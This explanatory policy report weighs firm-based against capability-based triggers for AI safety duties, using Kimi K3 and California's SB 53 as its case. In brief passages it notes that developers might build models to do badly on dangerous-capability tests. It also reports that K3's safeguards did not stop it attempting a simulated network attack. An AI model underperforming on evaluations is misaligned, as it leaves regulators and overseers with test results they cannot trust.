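# Should AI safety obligations attach to firms or to capabilities when the leading developers change?

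## The question and the kinds of trigger

AI safety obligations are duties that fall on developers of advanced artificial intelligence, typically to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish risk assessments and report accidents. Some come from statutes and executive orders, and others from companies' own promises. To decide whom the obligations bind, policymakers have tried picking out companies, by name or by size, and AI models, by what they can do or by how much computing went into them. While the same few companies build all the strongest models, the choice makes little practical difference because both methods cover the same firms. It matters more when other companies take the lead, or when a company that legislators hadn't considered releases a model nearly as good as the leaders'.

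Something close to this happened to California's SB 53, a transparency law for AI developers, within ten months of its enactment in September 2025. The law's heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines this as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Legislators chose the revenue threshold deliberately. A California Assembly committee analysis lists its increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and the bill's findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

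On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models on sale from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders put it close behind. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat both models in one set of coding tests and ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. The research newsletter Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it "a true frontier model" from a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals.

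Moonshot also had far less income. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that it passed that mark in early March 2026, and Curry's *Moonshot AI Eyes IPO as Kimi K3 Drives ARR to $300M* (2026) gives $300 million for July. (Both figures scale recent income up to a full year.) Moonshot's revenue for calendar 2025, the year that counted, was therefore almost certainly well under $500 million. Unless an affiliate made up the difference, SB 53's heaviest duties did not apply to Moonshot, however capable K3 was. The law's lighter duties depend only on the number of operations used in training, which Moonshot did not give in its announcement.

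### Trigger and substance

An obligation has a trigger, the condition that decides whether it applies, and a substance, what it then requires. People who say that safety rules should "attach to firms" may mean either one. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the fullest case for regulating companies instead of models, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend focusing on the firm for both, but they grant that a law could focus on the firm for one and not the other. For example, a statute could apply to any developer that has trained a single model above 10^26 operations, a trigger based on the model, while nearly all of its substance concerns the firm, including its internal governance, its handling of trade secrets, and its checks on employees who might sabotage it.

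SB 53 mixes the triggers the opposite way, making what must be published about a particular model depend partly on the company's revenue. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish a short report with each new model, but only a company above the revenue threshold must add a summary of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments.

Companies' own safety frameworks attach obligations to firms, although their use of capability thresholds can make the obligations appear to attach to capabilities. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security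 and deployment controls. Each document binds only the company that wrote it, so if another laboratory builds a model over Anthropic's threshold, Anthropic's policy places no duty on that laboratory.

Several of the best-known reasons for regulating firms concern what the rules should require. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, for instance, that a developer might let a rival government steal a powerful training method, a failure that no inspection of its models would catch. That is a good argument for rules about how companies behave, but it leaves open which companies the rules should cover, and that choice mostly determines whether a duty still applies when the leading developers change.

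### Three ways to attach a duty to a firm

The loosest kind of trigger is a promise by a named company. Examples include the safety frameworks and the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023 and around the Seoul summit in 2024. Such a promise covers a new developer only if that developer makes it too.

A government can also single out a company by name. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those living in the United States, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. The department relaxed the controls about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), and Moonshot released K3 about two weeks after that. Some designations judge a company as a supplier and impose no safety duty.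 Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) recalled one such case, the Defense Department's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" in March.

Promises and designations, along with legal settlements, create named-firm obligations: duties that bind particular companies and do not pass automatically to whoever succeeds them.

A firm trigger in the strict sense sets a criterion that any company may come to meet, so nobody has to list companies by name. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or that plans to spend that much in the current one. A young laboratory can spend investors' money for years before it sells much, so a spending test may cover it earlier than a revenue test would. Including planned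 spending also lets the trigger apply before the money is spent, whereas SB 53's revenue test considers only the previous year.

### Three ways to attach a duty to a capability

Regulators have mostly used training compute as a stand-in for capability. It is measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, and it counts the total number of operations, not their speed. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of one high-end AI processor, would need more than 3,000 years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26. A hundred thousand such chips, running perfectly, would need about twelve days. Toner and Fist, who ran expert workshops on how to define frontier AI, explain that for a given type of model, more training compute goes with more ability, and that officials can define and check the number fairly easily. The link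 is loose, however. Moonshot credits K3's design and training methods with about a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over its predecessor, meaning more ability from the same computing.

A rule can instead apply to models that reach a set score on a test. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes this approach. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A demanding trigger can still have light consequences. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

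The remaining option is a trigger based on a model's ability relative to the best existing model. The word "frontier" is ambiguous here, since Toner and Fist found people using it both for models at the moving edge of what AI can do and for any model above a certain level of riskiness. These groups diverge over time, because a model that was dangerous in 2026 will be just as able to do harm in 2029, when it is far behind the most capable models. This report uses "frontier" only for the most capable AI models existing at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) allows a margin of one year, so a general-purpose system still counts as frontier if its results across many benchmarks trail the best by twelve months or less. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar definition.

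The EU AI Act combines this idea with a compute threshold. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, as Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. Rules that combine tests, such as this one and SB 53, have hybrid triggers.

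| What decides who is bound | Example | How a newcomer comes under it |
|---|---|---|
| Promise by a named company | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | It makes a promise of its own |
| Official designation of a named company | The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic | An official issues another directive |
| Criterion that any company may meet | The $1 billion spending test of Ball and Ramakrishnan | Its spending crosses the line |
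| Training compute | SB 53's 10^26 operations | It trains a large enough model |
| Measured ability against a fixed line | Executive Order 14409's hacking benchmark | Its model scores high enough, if someone tests it |
| Ability relative to the best model | The EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models | Its model comes close to the best |

### Three changes that go by one name

"The leaders changed" can describe quite different events, and they do not threaten the same rules.

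The simplest trigger is leader turnover, in which a rival overtakes the developer with the most capable models. If OpenAI passes Anthropic, or the reverse, both firms are large, train enormous models and have published safety frameworks. A spending criterion or compute threshold that covered them before the switch should still cover them afterward. Turnover is harder for obligations that attach to named firms. The new leader may not have made promises as strict as the old leader's, or may not keep them while it is ahead. An agency that has restricted one company's best model may not do the same to the next company when that company's model is stronger. A leader may also loosen its own promises under pressure from a rival, and changing which firms are named would not fix that.

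An entrant may also join the leaders without displacing any of them. Moonshot is the obvious candidate, and its entry would raise questions about every kind of trigger except perhaps the relative one. Voluntary commitments would cover it only if it had made any, and designation only if a government at home or abroad chose to designate it. A trigger based on revenue or spending might not apply until a year or two after the model's release, and a compute threshold might miss a laboratory whose better methods let it reach the frontier with less compute. A trigger based on measured ability should catch an entrant of any size, but somebody has to run the tests, and a foreign developer has no particular reason to submit its model to a classified American benchmark.

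Capabilities can also spread to other developers when the leading ones don't change. This spread is usually measured by the lag between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearing in a given class of models. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier that spring. According to The Decoder, CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has estimated the lag for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

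Much of the spread of capabilities happens through open-weight release and distillation. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does) and then run, host and modify the model themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats whether a model's weights are open as the most important distinction among ways of releasing it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) makes the point about hosting and modification for K3, whose weights Moonshot promised by 27 July. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so acquires much of its ability at lower cost. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of doing this on an industrial scale. If the accusation is right, K3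 is partly a case of spread and only partly a case of a new firm reaching the frontier by its own efforts.

K3 looks like an entrant on general and coding rankings but like a follower on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, where it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test built on 41 real software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, full control over what the target runs, while the best models averaged 20. These results were preliminary and came from a small set of tests. Still, K3 did better than the strongest earlier open-weight model, it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. A trigger based on general ability and one based on hacking could reasonably lead to opposite conclusions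 about the same model.

The spread of dangerous capabilities to more developers is the clearest problem for a firm-based trigger. Z.ai, another Beijing company, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and CAISI (2026) judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. A $500 million revenue threshold would miss such a developer. A trigger is under-inclusive when it misses developers or models that pose the risk, and over-inclusive when it catches those that do not. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a firm trigger may prove under-inclusive if dangerous capabilities proliferate, and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. California's legislators also wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It is an open question whether that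 is years away or only a few months.

A compute trigger faces a similar question, since a distilled model may inherit a dangerous ability without the large training run that would have brought it under the rule. Under a relative trigger, an older model drops out of the covered class as the best models improve, even though the older model hasn't changed. Dropping it may be sensible if defences have improved enough to stop attacks that worked last year, but may be a mistake if they have not.

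A fixed capability line would still cover the older model and every later one that matched it, so the number of covered developers could grow until the regulator could not keep up. Open weights also make it unclear whom the duty could usefully bind. A requirement to keep a model's weights secure has no effect once they are public, and the original developer cannot recall the copies. If that developer is in Beijing, American regulators have no direct control over the release, as Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) observed.

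## Arguments from regulatory theory for each trigger

Financial regulators have argued for years over a similar choice, because lending and other risky business can move from banks to companies that banking rules don't cover. The IMF (2014) drew the problem as a grid, with types of company on one axis and types of activity on the other. If a rule covers only one type of company, regulators lose track of an activity that moves to another type. If it covers only one activity, they can follow it from company to company, but they lose track of companies that switch to a different activity.

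In AI, advanced capabilities have both spread to new companies and come from new methods. Moonshot is much smaller than the leading American developers, but its K3 model came close to their best models in general and coding ability. A rule written for the old leaders would miss Moonshot. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, got much of its ability from computing done while it answered a question, after training had ended, so a rule written for giant training runs might miss models like it.

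Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, compare the two kinds of rule in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. In their terms, an activity-based rule constrains one activity on its own. An operating standard for payments, for example, applies regardless of what else the payment company does. An entity-based rule constrains a combination of activities inside one company, as a bank's minimum capital requirement does, since it depends on both the bank's lending and its funding. They prefer activity-based rules where the breakdown of a single activity would cause the crisis and regulators can control that activity without looking at the rest of the company. They prefer entity-based rules where the danger comes from the combination, and they think regulators can often use both.

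Their test concerns what rules require, so it doesn't directly settle which companies a rule should cover, but it does help sort the hazards of AI. A model that can break into corporate networks is dangerous whoever has it, so regulators need a trigger that covers any new developer whose models have that ability. Other hazards come from a combination of a laboratory's practices, as when it lets a flawed model guard the laboratory's own computer systems. The next leading laboratory may or may not make the same mistake. To oversee what goes on inside laboratories, regulators need a trigger that identifies a new leader soon after it takes the lead, and preferably before.

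The economists' advice about large technology companies that move into payments comes closest to advice about a newcomer in AI. They would start with activity-based rules, which hold such a company to the same standards as other payment companies. They would then add tighter limits for companies that dominate the activity, and entity-based rules because the failure of a company offering so many services could do wide damage. BIS's *Fintech regulation* (2021) also found a strong case for relying more on entity-based rules for these companies. An AI rule built this way would be strictest for whichever developer was dominant at the time, so its strictest requirements would apply to a new leader without amendment.

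### The case against counting operations

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the weaknesses of compute triggers. Their main example is SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations that SB 53 later adopted. No research identifies that number as the point at which models become dangerous. The bill's supporters meant it as a rough line between the models of early 2024 and the next generation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept rough lines, which are common in law, but they argue that training compute has become a worse guide to a model's ability.

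Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1, which OpenAI trained to reason through a question before answering. It does better when it has more computing and time for each question, but a count of training operations doesn't include that computing. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Within months, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Developers can also split a task among dozens or hundreds of small models working in parallel, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a team is safer than one large model just because each member took little computing to train.

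These examples count against compute triggers, but they support firm triggers only because of who made the models. OpenAI was one of the industry's biggest spenders, so a spending test would have covered it and all its small models. DeepSeek, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses as its example of a small company with highly influential models, soon reproduced the o1 approach. A high enough spending threshold could miss a company like that for the same reason that a compute threshold misses o1-mini.

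Compute triggers also require a definition of training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list some awkward questions that legislators would have to settle to write one. Many developers train on text that another model generated, and legislators would have to decide whether generating it counts. Training runs crash and restart from a saved copy, so some operations happen twice. A model that goes on learning after release might never finish training, in which case all of its use would count. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the smaller model is covered too. Different states could give different answers, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under whichever threshold applied.

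Heim and Koessler (2024), the best-known defenders of compute triggers, proposed in *Training Compute Thresholds* to count only pre-training, the long initial run on a huge body of data. They estimated that later refinement usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% for a general-purpose model. They also argued that the exact accounting matters little when the largest runs grow about fourfold each year. That was reasonable in 2024, but a year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for the later stages, with many observers expecting the share to rise. Counting only pre-training now leaves out more of the work that makes a model capable.

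Rules that apply to each new model run into a similar problem, because developers often make models by adjusting or combining old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or running. It would also have to report between those dates if it made a decision likely to add much ability or risk. Nobody would then need to decide whether a revised model was new. This is a good way to write the duty, but it doesn't depend on a spending trigger, since a law could require the same reports from any company that had trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations.

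Their argument about hazards that belong to no single model covers more than stolen methods and disloyal employees. Suppose a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Neither looks alarming alone, but the two together might be. Inspectors who looked only at models above a compute line would miss the weaker one. Or a company might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, where the risk would depend partly on its other systems and staff. The financial literature recommends entity-based rules for such combinations, and a company will have them as soon as it takes the lead, whether or not a regulator has noticed.

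### Spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law counts a company's research spending towards its $1 billion threshold only if the research aims at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks with something like human adaptability. A carmaker with a large research budget and a small AI team would therefore not be covered. This definition answers part of the criticism in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which warned against generic tests of company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by head count, while a huge company in another industry may qualify although it is only experimenting with AI. The report also objected that small companies can build influential and risky models, and a spending test doesn't solve that problem.

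Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators would probably amend a firm trigger less often than a compute trigger. They argue that the companies at the frontier and their spending change far more slowly than models do, and that legislators without technical training can follow company spending more easily. They give no data for this. A spending test can still work when the leaders change, as long as the amount that leaders spend stays stable. If Google overtakes OpenAI, both remain far above the spending threshold and the law doesn't have to change. But if a company spending $200 million a year takes the lead, the test would not cover it, even if the rest of the industry changes slowly.

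A company could evade such a test by splitting into several, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already deals with this tactic. Banking regulators ask whether companies are under common control, and labour law can treat linked companies as a single employer. Only five to ten American firms are building the most advanced systems, so it would be conspicuous if one tried to split up.

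The reply works well for a known leader, but regulators may not be watching a newcomer, and a foreign one may keep its accounts out of their reach. A small laboratory that distils a rival's model also gets some of the benefit of the rival's research budget, but no court would add the two budgets together, because the companies aren't under common control.

The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the line. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that firm triggers would still be necessary, because whoever has the most capable models will run into new risks first, and society needs to learn about them. Legislators could write a second set of firm rules for companies with risky models behind the frontier if there were a manageable number of them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that the number would stay manageable. Governments might then restrict who may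 possess or use powerful models, but they fear that such rules would threaten personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close international cooperation. They are most confident about spending heavily to make power grids and other critical systems harder to attack, probably with the help of the best models, so their response to the spread of abilities relies more on defence than on any trigger.

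### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk, because it predicts a model's error rate, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it could do, and each of these links is imperfect. They would therefore use compute only to decide which models developers must report and test, and use the test results to decide which safeguards the developer needs. That is why they approve of the EU AI Act's rebuttable presumption.

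The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it can apply before training starts, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. A large run takes months of planning and a great deal of money, so a developer can estimate the operations in advance, and the law can require it to protect the model against theft from the first day. Compute is also easy to calculate, and with a given method a developer can't use less of it without getting a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, since a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million on Heim and Koessler's rather optimistic assumptions about chip rental, against $7 million for 10^25. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that without some filter every new model would need expensive testing for dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford but many start-ups couldn't.

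*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares compute with the alternatives. It sorts thresholds into four types, all familiar from other fields of regulation.

| What the threshold measures | Example in AI | Similar rule elsewhere | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Businesses with ten or fewer workers skip some injury records | At any time |
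| The cost of development | Operations used in training | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit | As an estimate, before training |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts of lead per million | Once the model exists |
| Its impact | Number of business users | Platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU face closer scrutiny | After release |

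The report recommends starting from the aim of the rule. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can measure the size of the developer. If they want to prevent misuse, they should look at what the model can do, and if they fear that society will come to depend on a model, they should count its users. A user count has an advantage when the leading developer changes, because it follows customers to the new company. But users can be counted only after release, and the developer of an open-weight model may not know how many people are running it.

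The two works disagree about which measure outsiders can check. Heim and Koessler favour compute because cloud providers can confirm how much a customer used without seeing its secrets. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that outsiders can rerun a test, whereas checking compute may require someone to monitor the machines. For a foreign newcomer, the California view looks stronger. American and British officials tested Moonshot's K3, but the company's announcement gave no operation count for them to check. The problem extends beyond foreign developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the American, European and British arrangements all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and that no government could verify them independently.

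### Lines that go out of date

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of capability as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, cites estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, after about two and a half years, developers could use 10^25 operations to train a model that matches one trained with 10^26. A newcomer could then build a model as capable as those that once brought the leading developers under the rule, yet remain below the threshold.

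A spending threshold would go out of date faster, because computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that AI chips' operations per dollar double about every 2.1 years. Together, the two trends would cut the computing cost of a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. What cost $1 billion at first would cost about $290 million a year later and $80 million the year after that. This is a rough guide, since researchers' pay doesn't fall at that rate and either trend could stop. The leaders would presumably still spend more than $1 billion on newer models, so the threshold would still cover them, but it would miss more and more of the companies that had reached the capabilities the leaders had two years before.

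Regulators could lower a compute threshold to keep up, but they would then cover many small developers and have far more models to supervise. Raising it would keep the number small but exempt capable models. Heim and Koessler, who describe this dilemma, mention the option of a threshold that adjusts automatically, such as one that always stays a factor of ten below the largest training run. That would work if a rival passed the leader by training an even bigger model. But if a newcomer caught up through better methods while the leaders kept building larger models, the threshold would rise further above the newcomer's training runs. A fixed threshold could cover far more models than the handful legislators intended. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

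Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made several of these criticisms in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubted that training compute tracked risk and expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly. She also warned that computation during use could greatly improve a model's abilities without counting toward its training compute. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to select models for closer review. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought refinements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations.

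Hooker's warning about computing at the time of use came true almost at once, with o1. By early 2025, Caputo (2025) saw growing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for rules that assumed it would continue. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the main compute thresholds yet addressed computing at the time of use, though it still supported them as a useful first screen. Heim and Koessler's point still holds in that a crude filter does little harm if the models it misses are weak. But after a change of leader, one of the strongest models may come from a company whose methods need less compute, and the filter could miss it.

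### Closing the loopholes

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) aim to repair compute triggers. They examine four ways to increase a model's capabilities without crossing a compute threshold. The paper addresses the EU AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and has since been revoked.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
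|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further | A detectable general gain once it reaches about 15% of the original compute | Count it towards the line above 15% |
| Reuse, including distillation | The same ability for as little as a tenth of the compute | Cover any model whose "teacher" was above the line, or lower the line tenfold |
| Expansion: adding new parameters to a trained model | A saving of 20 to 76% | Lower the American line to 5 × 10^25 operations, or to 2 × 10^25 for caution |
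| More computing for each answer | About a hundredfold saving in training, for 100 to 1,000 times more computing per answer | Convert the extra into training operations and add it |

The 15% figure comes from a published scaling law in which a model's error is inversely proportional to its training compute raised to the power 0.15. Runs of the same size differ by about 1% in error, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a 2% improvement, which is unlikely to be chance. Reducing error by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute, and they round the extra 14.4% up to 15%. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so the rule would exclude the tens of thousands of lightly modified models that people share online but cover a developer who was really continuing the original training.

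Distillation matters most when capabilities pass from one company to another. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains a huge model, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. They propose covering the smaller model whenever the larger one exceeded the compute threshold. The same rule would cover a new developer of any size that distilled a competitor's above-threshold model. It is their only compute rule that applies directly when a capability passes from one firm to another.

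This remedy would be hard to enforce because it requires proof of which model the newcomer reused. The newcomer has a strong incentive to deny where its training data came from. A company may notice suspicious use of its model, as Anthropic says it did, but an accusation from a competitor is a poor basis for a legal duty. Pistillo and Villalobos's other remedy, a compute threshold ten times lower for models built by reuse, doesn't require anyone to identify the original model, but officials would still have to know that the developer had reused one. They considered enforcement practical because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024. They admit that the number could grow quickly, because these techniques are cheap. For example, a team of six built Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

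To account for computing at the time of use, they estimate a normal amount per answer and treat anything above it as extra training. A model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 per request. If the developer raised that to 10^14, they would treat the model as though its training had taken 10^26 operations, well above the EU's threshold. They note that this makes each answer expensive, so it may be an uneconomic way to avoid the rules. With an open-weight model, however, whoever downloads it decides how long it works on a question, so users could push it over the threshold without the developer's involvement.

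These repairs would make the count a better guide to ability but a worse filter, because officials could no longer just add up operations. They would have to estimate how much each technique was worth for each kind of task. Heim and Koessler considered a similar measure called effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for better algorithms, and advised regulators against it. Effective compute can't be known before training, it depends on which performance test one chooses, and checking it might expose a company's methods. If regulators need that much information about a model, they might do better to test the model itself.

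### Waiting for a danger to appear

A trigger based on dangerous capabilities applies no matter who built the model or how, so it would seem to suit a changing industry best. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would give developers a perverse incentive not to look for dangerous capabilities or publish what they find, because a discovery would bring regulation. That could do serious damage, since governments and the public still learn most of what they know about these risks from the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think much of the point of regulating now is to gather evidence about poorly understood dangers, and a rule that applies only after the evidence exists can't do that. They would consider a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, but only with caution. Heim and Koessler add that a company could choose easy tests or deliberately build a model that did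 badly on them.

Using a compute or spending threshold as a first filter removes part of the incentive not to test. If every developer above the threshold has to test its models, a company above it can't escape the rules by not testing, though it could still test badly. The incentive remains in full below the threshold, where an efficient newcomer would have no duty to test and a good reason not to. Regulators also know least about such a developer.

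Governments can get round this by doing the tests themselves, which is easy with open-weight models because officials can download them. But once officials can download a model, so can everyone else, and it is too late to require better security or a delayed release. Testing before release needs the developer's cooperation, or a law that can compel it.

Whether combining triggers avoids these problems depends largely on whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". Ball and Ramakrishnan mention both options without choosing between them. If a company must be over both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, as for SB 53's heaviest duties, the law misses every developer that either test alone would miss. If one threshold is enough, the law misses only developers that are under both. A company like Moonshot would then be covered as soon as one of its models needed a large enough training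 run, however little the company earned. This wider coverage would increase over-inclusion, with more companies to supervise and more small ones among them.

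## Studies of how often leading firms are displaced

A rule that names today's leading AI companies becomes weaker the sooner other companies replace them. AI is too young to have a long record, but economists and marketing researchers have tracked the leaders of other industries for decades, mostly by market share. They found that the top company in an established market usually keeps its position for a decade or two. In some new product categories, half of the first leaders lost their position within five years.

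### How long leaders have lasted

The economist John Sutton's *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate* (2004) followed 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, from beer to cash registers, between 1974 and 1999. He took the two companies with the largest market shares in the fifth year of his data and checked when the smaller first overtook the larger. This happened in 9 industries within five years and in 11 within fifteen. No company that entered during the period took the lead in its industry. Sutton chose Japan partly because mergers there are rare, whereas in American or British data a leader might disappear only because another company had bought it.

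To judge whether leads were long or short, Sutton also compared the record with a random walk, in which the gap between two equally able companies grows or shrinks each year by chance. Leads in such a process last surprisingly long, so a long lead is weak evidence that the leader is more able than its rivals. His simulations predicted about 15 overtakings in fifteen years, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 19, and 11 occurred. Across his tests, leaders lasted somewhat longer than chance would suggest, though he warned that another set of industries might give a different answer.

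In *The persistence of market leadership*, Kato and Honjo (2009) studied Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2004 and found that leaders kept their position for 20 years on average. Leaders lasted longer in industries that need a lot of capital or have legal cartels, and for less time where research spending was high, demand was volatile or imports were strong. Developing frontier AI takes a great deal of both capital and research, so these results don't clearly predict how long its leaders will last.

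*Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) recorded the market-share leader among consumer brands in 125 product categories in seven different years between 1921 and 2010. Depending on the era and the type of product, half the leaders had lost their place after 12 to 52 years. They very rarely regained it, and leads were shorter in recent eras. The sample probably makes leaders look safer than they were because, as strategy+business notes, it leaves out products that declined dramatically, such as typewriters. It therefore doesn't count typewriter companies that lost their customers to computer makers.

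Leads are much shorter when studies start with the first company to sell a new kind of product. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) examined 36 product categories using articles and books, written where possible when each market was young. Earlier researchers had mostly surveyed surviving companies, and 52% of the businesses in one large database classified themselves as pioneers. Golder and Tellis found that 47% of the true pioneers had failed and only 11% still led. In the 16 categories that began after the Second World War, the pioneer's median time in the lead was five years. MITS, for example, sold the first personal computer in 1975, but by the time of the study the leader was IBM, which had entered in 1981.

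The study also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market first started to grow quickly. They had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average. Only 8% had failed, and more than half still led their markets. If the AI companies of 2026 are early leaders, a list of them might last for decades, but if they are pioneers, it could be half wrong by 2031. Researchers will only be able to tell which they are in hindsight.

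*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) looked at the top four companies by sales in each American industry and checked whether they were still among the leaders four years later. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Innovation faces huge obstacles from big tech*, Bessen put the chance of dropping out at over 20% around 2000 and around 10% more recently. The team's earlier paper, *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (2020), found that this risk had risen for several decades from 1970 before it fell. Bennett, who measured whether top-ranked companies kept their place from one year to the next, found that their staying power has risen steadily since the 1970s. Both therefore found that leading companies have become less likely to be displaced since 2000.

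Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the decline in displacement to software that leading companies write for their own use, such as Walmart's systems for managing stock. Rivals can't buy this software, and a large company can spread its cost over more sales than a small one can. Olmstead-Rumsey (2022), in *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown*, points to the challengers instead, because small firms' patents were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s.

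### Why leaders hold on and why they fall

Economists have two standard models of whether a leader or a newcomer will try harder to develop the next product, and the models give opposite answers. In the first, which Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published in 1982, a monopolist and a would-be entrant bid for the same invention. Suppose that if the monopolist wins, it keeps the market to itself and earns 120 a year. If the entrant wins, competition pushes prices down, so the monopolist earns 40 and the entrant 50. Winning is worth 80 a year to the monopolist (120 minus 40) and 50 to the entrant, so the monopolist bids more. The same result follows whenever a single company would earn more than two competitors combined.

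Jennifer Reinganum changed the assumptions in a 1983 paper. In her model, nobody knows when the invention will arrive, but spending more makes it likely to come sooner, and the invention is so good that whoever gets it takes the whole market. Suppose the winner earns 200 a year and the loser nothing. The entrant earns nothing now, so getting the invention a year earlier is worth 200 to it. The incumbent already earns 100 a year from the old product, so getting the invention a year earlier adds only 100 to its income. The incumbent still wants to avoid losing the race, but because it gains less from an earlier invention, it spends less than the entrant and is less likely to win.

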